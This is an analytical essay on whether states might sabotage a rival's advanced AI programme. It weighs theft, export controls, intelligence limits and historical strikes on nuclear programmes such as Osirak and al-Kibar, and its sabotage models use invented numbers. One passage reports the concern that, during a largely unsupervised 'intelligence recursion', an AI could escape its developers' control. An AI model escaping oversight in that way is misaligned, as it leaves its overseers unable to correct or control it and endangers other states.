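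The idea that a state leading in AI might attack its rival has already entered policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting such strikes. The report itself recommends only an exercise, although an exercise on intervention could hardly leave out the use of force.

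### Stealing the capability instead

Destruction leaves both states without the capability, whereas theft gives the thief a copy. A good chance of stealing the model weights in time raises *a* in the condition. Theft also usually carries a smaller risk of war than destruction, since governments spy on each other constantly and rarely fight over it.

Suppose the excluded state in the example could try to steal a model that would fully offset its rival's. The attempt would add 1 to its losses and have a 40 per cent chance of success. Its total expected loss would be 30 if it waited, 27 if it committed sabotage and 19 if it attempted the theft. After the attempt, it would learn whether it had succeeded. If the theft had failed and there was still time, the state could still turn to sabotage. A state with good spies therefore has a reason to delay sabotage, but not necessarily to give it up.

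CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, so American analysts expect their own country to choose theft over destruction in at least some circumstances. China may also be well placed to steal American AI technology. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that US security is probably too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American AI projects. Following a project is easier than copying its model weights, but the two require some of the same access.

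A stolen model, like one handed over in a deal, might be of little use to a country short of chips, especially if the decisive advantage came from millions of copies working together. The leading state could also keep improving its own version. Theft may come too late if the leading state can act on its advantage within weeks.

Better security can raise or lower the danger of sabotage. If the leading state protected its weights so well that *a* fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the excluded state's gain from an attack would rise from 9 to 13.5, more than the cost of 12. But the same precautions would make digital sabotage harder. If they also reduced *s* from 0.5 to 0.3, the gain would be 8.1 and the state would wait. Network security does not stop missiles, so a leading state that prevented theft without protecting its buildings could make a physical attack more attractive.

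Successful spying can also provoke the leading state. In Bas and Coe's model, espionage increases λ, the chance that a rival will soon have the technology, and a state with a monopoly reacts quickly to such an increase. If the leading state discovered a theft in progress, it might attack before the thief could use the stolen AI.

### Export controls and Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) describes US rules that bar TSMC from supplying Chinese companies with chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer.

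Critics can argue that the controls give China less reason to spare these factories. If China relied on TSMC for its own AI, destroying the plants would damage China too, and that damage is part of *k* in the condition. Suppose it raises the cost of sabotage from 12 to 17, which exceeds the gain of 15. If controls have already cut China off, the cost is only 12 and sabotage becomes the better choice. Controls also make it harder for China to catch up, which lowers *a* and increases the gain. The obvious historical comparison is Japan's decision for war in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil.

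The effect may not be large. Controls cover only a small share of the chip trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Chinese manufacturers would still suffer if they lost Taiwan's ordinary chips, which go into cars, phones and industrial machines. China also regards Taiwan as its own territory and hopes to govern it, so it would be wrecking the most valuable industry on an island it wants.

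Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would do little to stop an AI that was nearly finished, because the United States already has most of the world's advanced clusters and they would keep running. The attack would reduce the supply of new chips over the following years, although TSMC's plant in Arizona would survive. Such an attack therefore suits a government that fears a long race more than one that fears a sudden breakthrough.

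The risk of war probably matters more than all of this. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. An open attack on the island is unlikely to be seen as limited sabotage. If it raised *e* from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss from war alone would be 16, and China would have reason to hold back whether or not it could buy the chips. Controls may well weaken one of China's reasons for sparing the factories, but that reason is unlikely to be the main one.

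The effect of controls on China's chances of catching up is harder to judge. Controls encourage smuggling, methods that need less computing power, and a domestic chip industry. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation* described smuggling as relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency as years if not decades away. IAPS notes that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China may be left working on new designs that make better use of scarce chips.

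If controls did push China towards self-sufficiency, it would have a better chance of building an offsetting capability and more AI of its own to lose, both reasons to wait. But it would also depend less on Taiwan, so it would lose less if the factories there were destroyed. Only the first two changes are relevant to an attack on American data centres, so a more self-sufficient China would have less reason to attempt one.

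### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, a well-known 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China would conquer an island without its most valuable industry, and Chinese high-tech companies would lose a vital supplier in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris wanted to deter an invasion without relying on an American promise to fight. To make the threat credible, they suggested an automatic mechanism, since a Taiwanese government might hesitate to ruin its own economy.

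The threat of demolition adds little if an invasion would stop the factories working anyway. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depended on constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. If he was right, China could not expect to capture a working chip industry, and demolition would mainly prevent anyone from restarting it later.

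The race for advanced AI also changes what the threat means to China. McKinney and Harris assumed that losing TSMC would badly hurt Chinese industry, and for ordinary chips it still would. But American AI companies now depend on TSMC's most advanced processes, and US controls keep most of that output from China. A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough might see the loss of the factories as partly a benefit. The more the United States cuts China off from Taiwan's chips, the less it can deter China by threatening to destroy the plants that make them.

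## How sure can a state be that a rival's AI will be decisive?

The sabotage condition represents the danger to the excluded state as a single number, *q*, the chance that its rival gains a decisive capability and uses it. With the losses in the worked example, a state that has no AI of its own and no prospect of an offset does better to attack once *q* passes 24 per cent. Real governments can only estimate *q*. They have to judge whether AI could ever overcome a nuclear arsenal, which experts dispute, and how close a particular foreign project has come to doing so, which its owners may be hiding.

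### How a lead in AI might become decisive

Nuclear deterrence between large powers depends on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missiles on submarines and trucks can survive a first strike because the attacker cannot find them all. An advanced AI might help find them by combining data from many sensors. It might also block launch orders with a cyberattack, or direct a missile defence that stopped the few weapons still fired in reply. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to locate submarines and mobile launchers, greatly improve missile defence, and produce swarms of tiny drones that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a few decades' technological lead destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost few soldiers of its own.

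Each of these capabilities could make up for gaps in the others. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. Fifteen warheads survive the attack, and an average of 1.5 reach their targets. The chance that at least one gets through is about 79 per cent, so the attacker should expect to lose a city.

The argument for a decisive advantage depends more on speed than on any particular weapon. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasoned that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days, the first project would probably finish before a second had begun. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion",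 in which AI does research fully autonomously rather than assisting people. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they expect a state with far better AI to gain most from inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that either of two countries only months apart in AI development could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

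Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. If autonomous research went ten times as fast as research does now, a lead of that length would equal nearly six years of research at today's pace. But the follower might start its own autonomous research seven months later and go just as fast. The dispute is largely about whether the leader could do anything irreversible with its AI in those seven months.

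### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks AI could not be decisive, at least against a state with well-organised nuclear forces. His essay in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues first objects that if writers may credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can invent a counter to every defence, making up the rules as they go along. A government that reasoned this way ought to try to destroy all AI work everywhere. Fearon asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

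A disarming first strike would be hard because the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that an AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would work only 37 per cent of the time. Real plans include backups, which raise the odds, but defenders can lower them with decoys and random movements. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that a defender could make the attacker's sensor data too hard for any computer to combine.

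Fearon thinks a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the target's government. States can also disconnect these systems from outside networks and exchange orders in randomised codes printed on paper. He considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. An opponent could overwhelm it with decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences.

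Good ideas also take time to become weapons. If an AI designed a superb drone swarm, its owner would still have to build factories, set up production and train units to use the drones, and people with conflicting interests would have to make thousands of small decisions at each stage. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains may go to whichever country best reorganises its defence industry, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI. Even an excellent defence industry would not let a country safely invade North Korea, which has a tiny economy but nuclear weapons that could destroy cities. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the weaker side can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing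 in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence.

The case is persuasive for a country with a large and varied arsenal, such as Russia, but it gives little reassurance to an excluded state without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not regard as vital. One of his examples is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He concedes that if only one side could clear its own networks of intruders while shutting down the other's command systems, its conventional forces would gain a large short-term advantage, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

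Delays can also hurt the defender. Fearon expects threatened states to restore their second-strike capability with countermeasures, but new submarines and launchers need factories and crews, just as the leading state's new weapons do. If the leading state could field a new tracking system in two years and its rival needed five to respond, the rival would be in danger for three years. Fearon accepts that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. His argument is therefore stronger against a lasting AI advantage than against a temporary but dangerous one.

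### What leaders believe

A government's decision to attack depends on what it believes at the time. Leaders in Beijing or Moscow may attack a project that could not have hurt them if they wrongly reject Fearon's argument, or wait too long if they wrongly trust it. Mueller argues in the same volume that what decision-makers expect matters more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress towards AGI. Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

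Experts can give leaders little certainty. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Those odds leave much room for doubt either way, and faster progress would not by itself disarm a rival. Mueller expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to absorb it. Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer.

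Politicians and companies add to the impression that the AI race will have a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such claims may be meant for voters or investors, but foreign intelligence services read them too. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the published expectations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives about AI-led research, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a fair reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify an attack, because the same argument would justify attacking over any alarming forecast that a state could not disprove.

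Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis question whether governments would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Handling this requires no special foresight, Hendrycks and Khoja answer, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This shows that a state would probably have plans for sabotage, but not that a leader would order an act that might start a war. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American company, which would lower their estimate of *q*.

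The same doubt about control can also raise the estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that during a recursion, with few people supervising, the developers might lose control of the AI. An AI that escaped its makers would threaten other countries even if the leading state's intentions were peaceful. An excluded state that takes this risk seriously has to include accidents in *q*, and no American promise about how AI will be used would remove that risk. The leading state's own allies might also worry about such an accident.

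Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded fears of a first strike can be dangerous during a crisis, because they make each side quicker to attack. Fearon thinks this is a more likely path to disaster than a premeditated first strike.

### When a state can arm in secret

Besides judging what AI can do in principle, a would-be attacker has to find out how far its rival has got. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, and that threats can therefore deter. If a rival can see every investment, it can credibly threaten preventive war, and the other government does not arm. Peace then needs no promises about the future, so the commitment problem does not arise. Deterrence can fail when a government hopes to arm unnoticed and present its rival with a finished weapon.

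In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, a government can pay 6 for a weapons programme that will later win it concessions worth 30 from its rival. A preventive war would cost the rival 12. The rival notices a programme with probability *p* and, if it does, attacks before the weapons are ready. There are no false alarms. As in the original model, the stronger rival makes the offers and concedes only what the other side could get by fighting, so an unarmed government does no worse in war than in peace.

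If the rival attacked only when it had proof, arming would be worth (1 − *p*) × 30 − 6, so the programme would be pointless when *p* is 0.8 or more. This corresponds to the condition Debs and Monteiro call a sufficiently informative signal.

At *p* = 0.5, arming in secret would be worth 9, so the government is tempted. But if it were certain to arm, the rival would attack without waiting for proof. If the rival were certain to attack, arming would waste money, so the government would not arm and the rival would have nothing to attack. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The government arms 57 per cent of the time. The rival always attacks when it has proof, and attacks 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't. War breaks out in 71 per cent of cases, and 36 per cent of these wars are against a government that never armed.

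Now suppose preventive war costs the rival 6 instead of 12. The government arms less often, only a third of the time, but 60 per cent of the wars are now mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against states that are not arming. This matters for AI because sabotage should cost much less than an invasion. It may therefore deter rivals from dangerous projects, but also lead to more attacks on harmless ones.

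Unlike a secret weapons programme, an AI project may pay for itself. In the example, only the cost of 6 makes arming unattractive when discovery is not certain. A company that expects to profit from a more capable model has no such cost, so discouraging it would require much better detection. The threat of losing expensive data centres would restore some of the deterrence if the company or its government believed it.

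### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration justified the war largely by Iraq's supposed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In Debs and Monteiro's account, Iraq could not commit itself to never building nuclear weapons, and the United States could not rule out that Iraq was already trying to build them.

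*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) explains why Saddam Hussein let inspectors into Iraq but did not cooperate fully, which kept alive the suspicion that he had weapons of mass destruction. Many people in his ruling circle believed he had them, and admitting that he did not would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world. He thought it might also encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He did not expect American ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq, and he believed his regime would survive whatever happened.

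Iraq fits the model well, but it is a single case and historians still argue about it. The United States had other motives for removing Saddam, and critics accuse the administration of exaggerating its intelligence. If it did, it was not making the kind of honest mistake the model describes. Still, the war showed that a powerful state can attack over weapons that do not exist, even after years of surveillance and inspections.

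### Waiting until the programme is nearly finished

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival either finds proof or does not. Real programmes advance in stages, and a programme at an early stage may fail without outside interference. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a nuclear programme over many periods. If the two sides have no deal, the watching state waits to attack until success seems imminent, with the same risk of a surprise as in Bas and Coe's 2012 model. Because its information is incomplete, it may also attack a programme that was not close to success.

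In the mathematical appendix, Bas and Coe divide the programme into two stages and calculate how a watching state's suspicion grows when it hears nothing. Suppose that each year the programme has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, and after that a 20 per cent chance of producing a bomb. After five years of hearing nothing, the watching state should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at 26 per cent, and after ten years at 36 per cent. The figure never rises above 44 per cent, because a programme that had been in the second stage for so long would probably have produced a bomb, and the model assumes that everyone would know.

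If the first step is easier than the second, silence is far more alarming. Swapping the two probabilities gives an estimate of 59 per cent after five years and 80 per cent after ten, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent. A state may therefore attack without new evidence, because too much time has passed since it last knew the programme was at an early stage.

An AI project could be worse for a rival state watching it than either example, because its owners could hide a finished system. Seeing no sign of success would therefore not reassure the rival.

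Most governments that feared a rival's bomb have not attacked, even when they believed it was close. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the research, preventive attacks took place in about 6 per cent of peacetime cases in which estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of those in which it was further off. Governments seriously considered attacking more than 14 times as often in the near cases.

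Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, so it does not always help the watching state. If that state's spies can reliably report that a rival's programme is still at an early stage, the state worries less, and the rival has less to fear from starting one.

### A warning sign that is usually right

Suppose that one foreign AI project in five is dangerous, and that an intelligence service has found a warning sign, such as a sudden order to keep a new model secret. Suppose also that this sign appears in 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 20 per cent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

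If 20 of 100 projects are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 16 of them and in 16 of the 80 harmless ones, then half of the 32 projects with the sign are dangerous. Half of all attacks based on the sign would therefore hit harmless projects. If only one project in 20 were dangerous and the sign were just as reliable, a project with the sign would have a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous, and about five attacks in six would be mistakes. Some dangerous projects would also lack the sign. In the first case, they make up four of the 68 projects without it.

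An excluded state might attack anyway. If it were sure that a dangerous project meant domination, *q* would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 when the sign appeared, well above the break-even point of 0.24. If it thought there was only an even chance that its rival would use the capability against it, *q* would rise to 0.25, barely above break-even.

A second warning sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise the probability of danger from 50 to 80 per cent. Independent signs are hard to find, though. American claims about mobile biological laboratories in Iraq rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. With AI, sudden secrecy, a large order for chips and rapid hiring might look like three separate warnings, but the launch of an ordinary commercial product could explain all three.

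### Why better intelligence can prevent attacks

The warning-sign example treats the share of dangerous projects as fixed. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the suspected government responds to the quality of its rival's intelligence. It may build a bomb, refrain, or refrain and open its facilities to prove that it has no bomb. Opening them would do little harm to some governments, but for others, like Saddam's, it would be worse than an attack. The rival receives an intelligence report that is correct with a known probability, then decides whether to attack a government that has refused inspection.

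In their main example, the report is right 80 per cent of the time and nine governments in ten would never open up. The table gives their results alongside the figures their formulas produce with the same payoffs and 90 per cent accuracy.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that the government builds a bomb | Chance of an attack | Chance of an attack after an all-clear, if it refuses inspection |
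|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 74 per cent | 73 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11 per cent | 18 per cent | 0 |

When intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, the attacker still strikes more than a third of the governments that have no bomb, refuse inspection and have been correctly reported as unarmed. It knows that poor intelligence tempts governments to build, so it does not trust a report that a government is unarmed. At 90 per cent accuracy, few governments risk building a bomb. A report that one has done so is then quite likely to be false, and the attacker sometimes holds back even after receiving one. Both sides gain from the better intelligence, so a suspected government might benefit from leaking accurate information to its rival's spies. It also has less need to open its facilities to inspection, and in this example even governments that would lose little by doing so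 stop allowing it.

With these payoffs, a modest gain in accuracy makes a very large difference. That result can't be relied on for AI, because the model assumes that both sides know how accurate the intelligence is and agree on what a bomb is. Nobody knows how often spies judge a laboratory's progress correctly, and "decisive AI" has no agreed definition. An AI company also has ordinary reasons to refuse inspection, such as protecting trade secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence of how dangerous its project was.

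The results suggest that an excluded state's ignorance of its rival's laboratories matters most. A state with no information about American laboratories might assume the worst and attack, when good spies might have told it that the feared project had stalled. A leading state that stops every leak may therefore make itself less safe, at least when it has nothing decisive to hide.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

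Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja note that developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings so large and hot that a company could not easily hide them underground. Few firms make the best chips, so another government can estimate where most of them have gone. Brundage adds that a chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so a foreign analyst who knows how many chips a country has can work out the most training it could have done.

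That ceiling reveals little about how the chips are used. Brundage judges that signals visible from outside are unlikely, on their own, to show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Better algorithms are even harder to detect. A method that needs half as much computing has the same effect as doubling the size of the data centre, but satellite photographs would not show the change.

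Outsiders can test a model once its maker releases it, but tests may give conflicting results, as they did for Kimi K3. Rendall and colleagues describe such measurements as imprecise and often inaccurate, and note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead.

Unreleased models are the largest gap in what a state knows about a rival's AI. If American companies held their best systems back for four months longer than Chinese companies did, a measured Chinese lag of seven or eight months would really be 11 or 12, and Beijing would have to learn this from spies. The American government might not know precisely either, since private companies own the models.

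The pace of progress is also hard to judge from outside, because a recursion would begin as a change in how a laboratory works. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think its early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves, play a crucial role in building new AI. Nobody has defined the point at which such help becomes the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat as a red line. People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI already has human-level intelligence, while many experts still expect AGI to take up to a decade.

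The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises this difficulty as an objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress towards superintelligence, and Arnold argues that doing so reliably is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A sudden jump in capability could catch a rival off guard.

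Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept verification, which would improve visibility over time. Until then, they rely partly on the laboratories' lax security, which lets a capable intelligence service learn a good deal. They also reject Abecassis's worry that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, saying that most projections allow months or years.

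Their first answer may be enough to defend MAIM against Arnold, but it does nothing to reassure an excluded state, which has to decide what to do with the information it has. The argument about timing matters more. Suppose a spy service has a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering that a recursion has begun. If the recursion takes a year, the service has a 93 per cent chance of discovering it before it ends. If it takes two months, the chance is 36 per cent, and the state has no time to confirm the report or decide how to respond.

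The excluded state also cannot rely on lax security, because laboratories that believe they are close to something decisive have good reason to tighten it. The state would then lose sight of the models just as they became most important, though it could still see the data centres. A government that expects this may act when a rival starts building a very large data centre, long before anyone knows what will run inside it.

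## What have states done when a rival neared a decisive weapon?

Governments have faced this kind of choice before, mostly when a rival was trying to build an atomic bomb. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when governments attack. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of another state that did not already have nuclear weapons.

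### How often states attack

Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, and most happen during wars. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) counted 16 from 1942 to 2007, including Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, strikes by both sides in the Iran-Iraq War, and American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Only two took place in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). The 2010 statistics stop in 2000, so they include only the first of these raids, and their evidence about peacetime decisions comes largely from plans that governments abandoned.

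Several states have planned attacks on a rival's nuclear program. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes American plans against China and North Korea, Soviet plans against South Africa, and Egyptian plans against Israel. India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other's nuclear facilities. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

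Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic target government, and sharply different foreign-policy interests. A team that reran the data and code in 2020 got the same coefficient for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications. Chance is unlikely to explain a result that strong, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Rerunning the code also can't show whether the original researchers judged correctly which plans to attack were serious.

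Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking or planning to attack. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's account of the cases, in which the United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because the consequences looked too severe. But the statistics count plans and attacks together, and fear of retaliation may stop a government from carrying out an attack even if it may not stop it from planning one.

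In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig uses a wider definition that includes cyberattacks, assassinations and covert sabotage, and reaches a larger total of 70 known operations from 1940 to 2023, some of them against nuclear-armed states. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Horschig still concludes that most states do not turn to such operations when diplomacy fails, especially when those that analysts attribute to Israel are excluded.

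The table lists the main cases, naming the state that attacked or considered attacking before its target. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts date its arsenal to the late 1960s.

| Case | Did the first state have the bomb? | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes | Held back | Soviet test in 1949 |
| United States and China, 1961–64 | Yes | Held back | Chinese test in 1964 |
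| Iran and Iraq, 1980 | No | Air raid during a war | Minor damage |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Air raid | A larger, secret Iraqi programme |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Yes | Air raid | No known attempt to rebuild |
| United States and Israel against Iran, about 2009–10 | Yes | Computer sabotage | A temporary setback |
| Israel and United States against Iran, 2025 | Yes | Air campaign | Wrecked plants, no inspections at the bombed sites |

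### Two programmes the United States left alone

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and knew the Soviet Union wanted its own. In Bas and Coe's model, a state with such a monopoly attacks at a much lower level of danger than a state without the weapon. Some Americans favoured an attack. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman's government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

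American officials thought they had years before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Officials also doubted that the United States could win a war quickly. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that a full atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not force a surrender or keep the Soviet army out of western Europe. In the terms of the sabotage condition, *s* was low and *e* was close to 1, because the attack would have started a major war. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong.

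President Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's government discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and even using tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, without success. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

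The feared consequences mostly did not follow. China built a small arsenal, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. But the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its chance of an offset (*a* in the condition) was close to 1. Its restraint is weak evidence of what a state with no offset would do.

### Osirak

Iran was the first to attack Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor. In 1977, Israel had proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities, but Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded in September 1980. Days later, Iranian jets hit the reactor on their way home from another raid and did little damage.

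On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Israeli agents had already blown up reactor parts in France in 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

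*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) compares estimates of how much plutonium Iraq's reactor could have made in a year. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram, Iraq 2, France 4 and Israel 8. If a compact bomb needs 5 kilograms, Iraq would have taken five years by the CIA's estimate and seven and a half months by Israel's. Either way, it would have had to fool the French technicians at the site. Reiter thinks they would have noticed, because making enough plutonium for one bomb required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. He thinks France would then have cut off the fuel.

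*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. It describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Saddam had jailed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979, but after the raid he brought Jafar back and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

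Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower route to a bomb, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, argues that this is why Iraq had no bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter replies that Osirak would have produced little plutonium under inspection, and that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a bomb anyway. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

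Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. There is good evidence that Iraq stepped up its nuclear efforts after the raid, but claims that the raid delayed Iraq by up to 15 years depend on guesses about a reactor that never ran. Israel was also lucky that Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, because the war and inspections that followed ended the programme. Without that invasion, Israel might have faced a bigger and better-hidden programme within 15 years of its raid.

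### Syria and Stuxnet

The raid on Syria worked better. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but feared the reaction to an attack without warning. Israel bombed the reactor itself that September. It did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

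In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation for such differences. After an attack, a state that has barely begun its program may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find a supplier. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel may or may not rebuild. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and the attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a bomb. Syria depended on foreign help and had one critical site, while Iran had its own engineers and several sites by the late 2000s.

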